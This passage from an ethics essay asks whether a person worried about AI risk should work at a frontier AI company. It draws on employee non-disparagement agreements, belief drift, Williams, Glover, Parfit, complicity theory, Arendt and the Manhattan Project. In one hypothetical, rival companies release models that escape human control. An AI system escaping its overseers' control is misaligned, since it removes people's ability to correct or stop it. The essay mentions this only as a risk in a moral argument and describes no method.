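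Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from any promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual, and said it was "incredibly sorry", according to NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees.

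The agreements restricted people who had left, but they also affected those who stayed. A worried employee or an applicant couldn't find out whether people had resigned over safety, and might have mistaken their silence for contentment. The agreements also made a threat to resign and speak out even less believable.

Current and former AI company employees published an open letter the following month. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observes that an organiser made only one specific complaint to the press, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggests that agreements the employees had signed may explain why they said so little. They may also have had little more to reveal.

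Ordinary confidentiality rules remain, and they can affect what an employee believes as well as what she says, because outsiders can't correct reasoning she can't show them. Elmore thinks people outside AI companies also keep quiet about AI's dangers if they hope to work at one or have friends who work at one. A commenter replied that people who want jobs in AI policy face stronger pressure to keep quiet, and that working at an AI company can give someone expertise and a bigger audience.

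Carlsmith negotiated his freedom to publish before he started at Anthropic. The company has to approve public writing about his work there. He can write about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he planned to tell its communications staff what he was writing about AI. He still expected social pressure and lack of time to limit him, and said that if he could no longer write as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

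### How to tell drift from learning

An employee may become less worried because she has learned something. She sees unreleased models and safety results that outsiders don't, and she may discover that a danger she feared is easier to prevent than she thought. 80,000 Hours accepts that colleagues can change someone's mind with good arguments. Carlsmith similarly won't rule out learning something that brings him closer to his colleagues' views.

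Learning and drift may feel the same to the person whose mind is changing. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company's relaxed view of some risk is right. If it is right, there is an 80% chance that she will come to share it. If it is wrong, there is still a 50% chance that she will, because of social pressure and money. Coming to share the view is therefore only weak evidence that it is right, and should raise her confidence in it from 50% to about 62% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5)).

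She can learn more by looking at why she changed her mind. The change looks like learning if it came from a result that she had said in advance would reassure her. It looks like drift if she can't name a reason, or if she knew the reason before joining and rejected it then. She can also try the argument on well-informed people who don't work for an AI company. They may reject a sound argument if the decisive evidence is confidential, and they have biases too. People whose friends all expect a catastrophe may find it as hard to change their minds as people inside a company do.

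The direction in which many employees' views change would also help distinguish learning from drift. People who are learning should sometimes become more worried, as Coxon seems to have done. If nearly everyone moved towards whatever view suited the company, drift would be the more likely explanation. A good study would ask people about AI risk before they started the job and every year afterwards, even after they left, and compare them with people who turned down similar offers. No such study appears to exist, so confident claims that these jobs corrupt people, or that they don't, rest mostly on anecdotes.

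### What a new employee can do about it

Defenders and critics have suggested many precautions, but nobody seems to have tested any of them on people at AI companies. A few have some support from experiments elsewhere.

One is to write down in advance the conditions under which she would leave. A commenter on Elmore's post suggested publishing two lists, one of events that would make her seriously consider leaving and one of events after which she would leave. The lawsuit experiment gives some reason to decide before joining, while she doesn't yet have a side. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 tests of "if this happens, I will do that" plans and found that the plans made people considerably more likely to do what they intended. But those people generally still wanted to reach their goal, and the engineer may no longer want to leave.

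A friend must therefore be able to check her conditions. "I will leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is useless, because she will be the one who decides whether it has. "I will leave if, after 18 months, I can't name a decision I changed" is much better. She should also list a change of role as a reason to leave, since 80,000 Hours warns that a company may steer people into work they didn't join to do. She can still rewrite the list, as Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause, but a friend with a copy will notice.

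Savings make it easier to act on such a list. If she takes home $300,000 a year and spends $100,000, each year of work pays for two years without a salary. She would then be less dependent on the job, though she may still want to keep it. Bailey, who was considering work at a frontier company, thought that committing to give away any extra pay would remove one temptation. The good that donations do didn't move him the way a large salary did, and he thought it would be worse to deny this to himself. A binding commitment made before the first payday seems safer than a plan to donate later.

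Having friends outside the company is a sensible precaution against the influence of colleagues. 80,000 Hours advises people to talk to some others whose income doesn't depend on the company's success, and suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. That advice has become harder to follow since OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute partly about their contacts with outsiders. An employee should get written permission for such contacts and choose at least one adviser who would be willing to tell her to quit.

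The precaution with the most direct experimental support is also one of the easiest. In a later version of the lawsuit experiment, *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked students to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before bargaining. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In related experiments, just telling students about the bias made no difference. Every few months, the engineer could write down the best reasons to think her work is doing harm and show them to someone outside her company.

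## Whether it is morally permissible to take part in order to reduce harm

Suppose the engineer's first four claims are true: her work adds a little danger, her influence removes more, competition doesn't undo what she achieves, and the job doesn't change her aims. Then taking the job makes everyone slightly safer. It may still be wrong, because most people think some acts are wrong even when the alternatives have worse results, and helping to build something that could kill everyone might be one of them.

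### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue regardless, and that the job will otherwise go to someone without scruples who would probably push the research faster.

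Utilitarians judge an act only by its effects on everyone's wellbeing. Williams thought they would have to tell George to take the job, and that they would find this obvious, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly.

Williams thought this was the wrong answer. It makes George responsible for what the other man would do, simply because George could have prevented it, an idea Williams called negative responsibility. It also treats George's opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among many, which he should set aside if the others outweigh it. But people build their lives around some of their commitments. If George has to drop his whenever somebody else's plans change which choice has the best outcome, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on his integrity, in the most literal sense.

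Williams didn't think integrity always came first. In his other example, a traveller called Jim reaches a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should, though he denied that this was obvious. The engineer's choice is more like George's, since Jim would do one terrible thing to save nineteen people in front of him, while she would work for years for a chance to have influence.

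But George isn't trying to change the laboratory's decisions. He would reduce harm by being less keen than his rival, so the worse he does the job, the more harm he prevents. The engineer needs her managers to respect her, so she has to be good at making models more capable. This means she does harm before she can do any good, and the good may never come.

Her hope of changing decisions also gives her an answer to Williams that George doesn't have. If she has built her life around preventing an AI catastrophe, taking a job to prevent one may express that commitment. This answer works only if she tries to change decisions. If she spends five years improving models and never raises an objection, she has given up her commitment in practice, even though she needed the money less than George did.

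Williams also pointed out that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, because he could still choose not to shoot. Likewise, competitors can make it expensive for an AI company executive to be careful, but the executive is still responsible for what he decides.

### If I don't do it, someone else will

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist side, which judges acts by their results, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975). His main example is a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because someone else would do it anyway. Glover noted that a hired killer or a torturer could make the same argument, since somebody can always be found for such jobs, but he still thought it was hard to refute.

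People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this question was little help, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if scientists took such jobs only when someone equally able would otherwise have taken them, there would be no more weapons research than before.

He thought the side effects of taking the job were a better reason to refuse. The scientist could look for more useful research elsewhere, which the other applicants might not do. If the scientist took the job, colleagues who respect him might think better of weapons research, and the disappointed applicants would only complain about the shortage of posts. If he refused on principle, he would make the field slightly less respectable and could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he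 took the job planning to work as slowly as he could without getting fired, he would have to deceive people constantly, which might corrupt the rest of his life.

The effects of one refusal can grow because it may encourage others. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Jacob Coxon's resignation encouraged colleagues, who started to speak publicly. However, a run of resignations can also leave a company with fewer staff who worry about safety.

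Glover accepted that side effects don't always justify refusing. A scientist might be right to take the job if nobody cares what he does, he has a large family to support, and he is unlikely to find other work. Few people with an offer from a frontier AI company are in that position.

Glover was much less sympathetic to people who refuse only to avoid doing wrong themselves. He called their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture, which said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover thought this could put too much weight on one's own virtue at other people's expense. He recalled a story in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull an old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave a beggar, her one good deed. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. If taking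 an AI job would make everyone safer, someone who turned it down to stay pure would be acting a little like her.

Glover added that people can admire someone's character and still think the person chose wrongly. For example, resigning on principle may be brave but mistaken, and an engineer who stays may be doing harm despite good motives.

One objection to Glover is that his view would be dangerous if widely known. Most people don't weigh consequences carefully and tend to favour themselves, so many would use it as an excuse. He replied that a moral view can be consistent even if it requires people to keep some of its conclusions quiet. That won't work for career advice, which has to be public. If the advice is that capabilities work is fine for people who will have enough influence, it will also attract people who wrongly think they will have it. A stricter rule might therefore do more good,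 even if it were wrong for a few people.

### When thousands of people each do a little

Thousands of employees can each think their own contribution to the danger is too small to matter. One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours argued similarly that the incentives for capabilities work far exceed any boost the organisation's readers would add as a group.

Glover answered with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's lunch. The following week they feel guilty and change their method. Each plate holds a hundred baked beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

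Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could notice that fraction alone. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' lunches, so each bandit has still taken a hundred beans, the equivalent of one whole lunch.

The same reasoning applies to the engineer. On the invented figures used earlier, she adds about 0.00015 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that amounts to about 12,000 deaths on average, which is small only in comparison with eight billion. The good she hopes to do is just as easy to underestimate, since a decision that removes 0.1 percentage points of risk would save eight million lives on average. She may therefore have a good case, but it has to rest on her influence, because she can't dismiss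 the harm as negligible.

Glover made an exception for sharp thresholds, such as elections, where a vote has no effect on the result if the same candidate would have won without it. The engineer can't know in advance whether a model launch would happen on the same day without her, so she can't assume that this exception covers her work. If she has a one-in-1,000 chance of bringing the launch forward by 90 days, she brings it forward by 0.09 days on average.

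The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each turn a dial that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause agony. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) claimed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if its own effect is negligible. He argued against dividing the total harm into equal shares, and thought people should ask both what difference each act makes and what the acts do together.

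According to the New Statesman, Jeff McMahan called Parfit's solution "not uncontentious". It seems to imply that turning the dial all the way up on one victim is no worse than turning it up one notch on a thousand. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment, which accounts for how likely and how bad each harm is, deals better with tiny effects on large numbers of people. Parfit also changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that the mistake was his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects".

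For most AI employees, estimating the average harm is enough. Each of them slightly changes the probability of a disaster, so explaining why that matters doesn't require a theory about sets of acts.

Harm that would have happened anyway is harder to judge. Suppose three companies are about to release models that will escape human control. If any one of them stops, the other two will still cause the disaster, so none of the three makes a difference. Petersson traces Parfit's view to cases like this in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*. He suggests that an act's causal link to a particular harmful event is what ties it to the set, even if the event would have happened without the act. If the engineer's model is the one that escapes, her work helped cause the disaster, and saying that a rival's model would have escaped a month later is a poor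 defence.

She can also reply that she belongs to a smaller group, the worried employees who push their companies to be careful. If this group removes more risk than it adds, it seems odd to blame her for belonging to the larger group of everyone who builds AI. But she belongs to both, and a fair test is whether the world would be safer if all the worried employees had stayed out. Nobody knows the answer, but it doesn't depend on the size of her own contribution.

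### How complicit the engineer would be

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin discuss the aid agencies that fed refugees after the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in camps that the killers controlled. The killers took some of the aid and used the camps to regroup. Lepora and Goodin argue that helping people in such a situation can make someone complicit and still be right. The engineer can therefore admit complicity and claim that the good she does outweighs it.

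Their account of how much blame a contributor deserves is roughly

(responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A contributor's responsibility depends on whether she acts voluntarily and whether she knows, or should know, that she is contributing to something wrong. If someone forces her to take part, or she couldn't have known what she was doing, she deserves little or no blame. Under the formula, she deserves more blame if she also shares the wrongdoer's purpose, but she can be complicit without sharing it.

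How much she contributes depends partly on how essential her help is. Lepora and Goodin hold that help can count even if the wrong could have happened without it. Someone who gives burglars a spare key is complicit even if they turn out not to need it, because they might have needed it. By the same reasoning, a replaceable engineer still contributes, though less than a researcher who solves a problem nobody else could. A safety researcher can contribute too, if the company uses her results to justify a release it would otherwise have delayed.

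In terms of knowledge, the safety-minded employee is more responsible than her colleagues for what she helps the company do, because she believes the work endangers people. An engineer who has honestly concluded that AI is harmless may be mistaken, or careless about the evidence, but he doesn't think he is endangering anyone. The fear that makes her more responsible is also her reason for wanting to influence the company.

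It is less clear whether an engineer who joins to reduce harm shares the company's purpose. The wrong, if there is one, is building these systems while the risk is so high, even though nobody there wants a catastrophe. An engineer who joins only to slow the company down doesn't share the purpose of building them. If she wants her careful company to win the race, she shares it at least in part and can't call herself a reluctant participant, though she may be right about the race.

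All this assumes that the company is wrong to build frontier AI. If the company is morally permitted to build it, its employees are not complicit in wrongdoing by helping.

### People who never agreed to the risk

One reason to think the company is doing wrong is that it puts people in danger without asking them. A surgeon may perform an operation that has a 10% chance of killing the patient if he agrees to it, but if he is able to decide, she may not operate without asking him, even if she is sure it is in his interest. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI is higher than 10%, and nobody has asked most of the people who would die.

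But it can't always be wrong to impose a risk without consent. Every driver puts pedestrians in danger, and if every pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. People accept the risks of driving because they are small for each person, most people benefit from roads, governments regulate drivers, and victims can claim compensation. If Hubinger is right, the risk of extinction from AI is much larger. Regulation is also still weak, and nobody would be left to compensate. People would share some of the benefits, such as new medicines, and someone dying of an incurable disease might gladly take the risk. Others wouldn't, so whether to take it should be a public decision.

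A defender can say that elected governments know about the risk and have allowed the companies to continue. This is some evidence of consent, but it covers only people whose governments have any power over the companies, and the companies lobby those governments over the rules.

A better reply for the engineer is that refusing the job would leave people facing the same risk or a greater one. Suppose a man has a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe if the engineer refuses the job and a 19.99% chance if she takes it. He would surely want her to take it. The captives in Jim's case were begging him to accept the captain's offer, and people who face the risk from AI might beg the engineer to take the job if they knew the numbers.

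If her numbers are right, this is a strong reply to someone who complains about her joining. It works less well for the companies. Together they could remove most of the risk by stopping, so people can complain that they don't, even if it wouldn't help for any one company to stop alone.

The reply also depends on her having no safer way to get the same influence. People who face the risk could ask her to push for caution without making models more capable, for example by taking a safety job or working for an outside evaluator. Williams admitted that his examples arbitrarily restrict the alternatives, and thought George's case was especially open to that objection. Most engineers who get such an offer have more choices than George.

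Finally, the captives could see what the captain was offering, but the public can't check the engineer's estimate of her own influence. She earns a large salary if the estimate leads her to join, and everyone else suffers if it is wrong. She can partly make up for this by supporting outside tests and laws that let the public decide, but she can hardly claim to be acting for people who had no say if she helps her company weaken those laws.

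### Hannah Arendt on the lesser evil

After the Second World War, many Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis said they had stayed to prevent something worse. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt replied that people who choose a lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. The Nazis had introduced their measures against Jews gradually, and at each stage people cooperated because they thought refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She also pointed out that every government, even a dictatorship, needs many people's support and would be helpless if enough of them withdrew it.

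Someone at an AI company who always compares it with a worse one could make the mistake Arendt described, even though AI companies aren't trying to murder anyone and their employees can resign without fearing for their lives. She might accept a shorter test this year because a rival tests even less, and a weaker safety threshold next year for the same reason. Each decision is better than the rival's, but after several she is helping to release a model under conditions she would have rejected when she joined. She can guard against this by setting conditions for leaving before she starts the job and comparing each decision with them.

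Arendt's objection doesn't show that staying is always wrong. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in Copenhagen and a member of the Nazi Party, learned that the Germans were about to deport Denmark's Jews. He warned Danish politicians, and more than 7,000 people escaped to Sweden. He could do this only because he had kept his post. But he also had to defy his government, so someone who stays to reduce harm has to be willing to do the same.

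### Leaving and objecting in the Manhattan Project

The scientists who built the atomic bomb faced a similar choice between leaving and staying to object. Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, but this didn't slow the project. Security officials suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so he had little chance of persuading them to follow. He moved into medical physics and had much more influence later through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found in 1957. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control there, and Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

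Others objected from inside the project. James Franck, a physicist at its Chicago laboratory, had joined on the condition that, if America built the bomb first, he could give his views on its use to someone at the highest level. In June 1945 he and six colleagues, including Leo Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Within days, a panel of the government's scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, said they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

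In July, Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the terms in detail and still refused to surrender, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, held on to the petition until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later.

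So neither Rotblat nor those who stayed prevented the attack. The Chicago scientists had little bargaining power by then, because they had finished most of their work and the army already had what it needed. They would have had much more in 1943, but most of them feared a German bomb then and didn't want to slow down. AI employees who plan to object later could be in the same position.

The insiders did achieve something after the war. Scientists from Chicago and the project's other sites campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. In 1946 Congress instead passed a law that put a civilian commission in charge. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write the report, also helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which still warns about nuclear weapons. Politicians listened to the scientists because of their expertise, which they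 could now use without working on weapons.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime programme with one customer, so its scientists couldn't take their case to the press or move to a competitor. AI employees can do both. An atomic bomb kills people when someone decides to use it, so the Chicago scientists could concentrate on a single decision by the president. An AI system might cause a catastrophe that nobody intended, possibly before its release, and there may be no single decision as important as the president's.

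The builders of the atomic bomb considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and accidentally kill everyone. Before testing the bomb, they calculated that this was practically impossible. Many people who build frontier AI have no similar assurance that their work won't kill everyone.

In Philosophy Now, Forge argues for refusing all war research. He doesn't judge Szilard and other well-meaning weapons researchers harshly, because it wasn't clear in their time how far work done for one purpose could be used for another. AI employees can learn from the history of the atomic bomb, so they have less excuse for being surprised by what others do with their work.

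Rotblat's choice was also easier in one respect, because he could tell when his reason for joining, the fear of a German atomic bomb, no longer applied. Someone who builds AI because rivals are building it may never get such clear evidence that her reason is gone, since the rivals are real and her own company's progress gives them a reason to continue.
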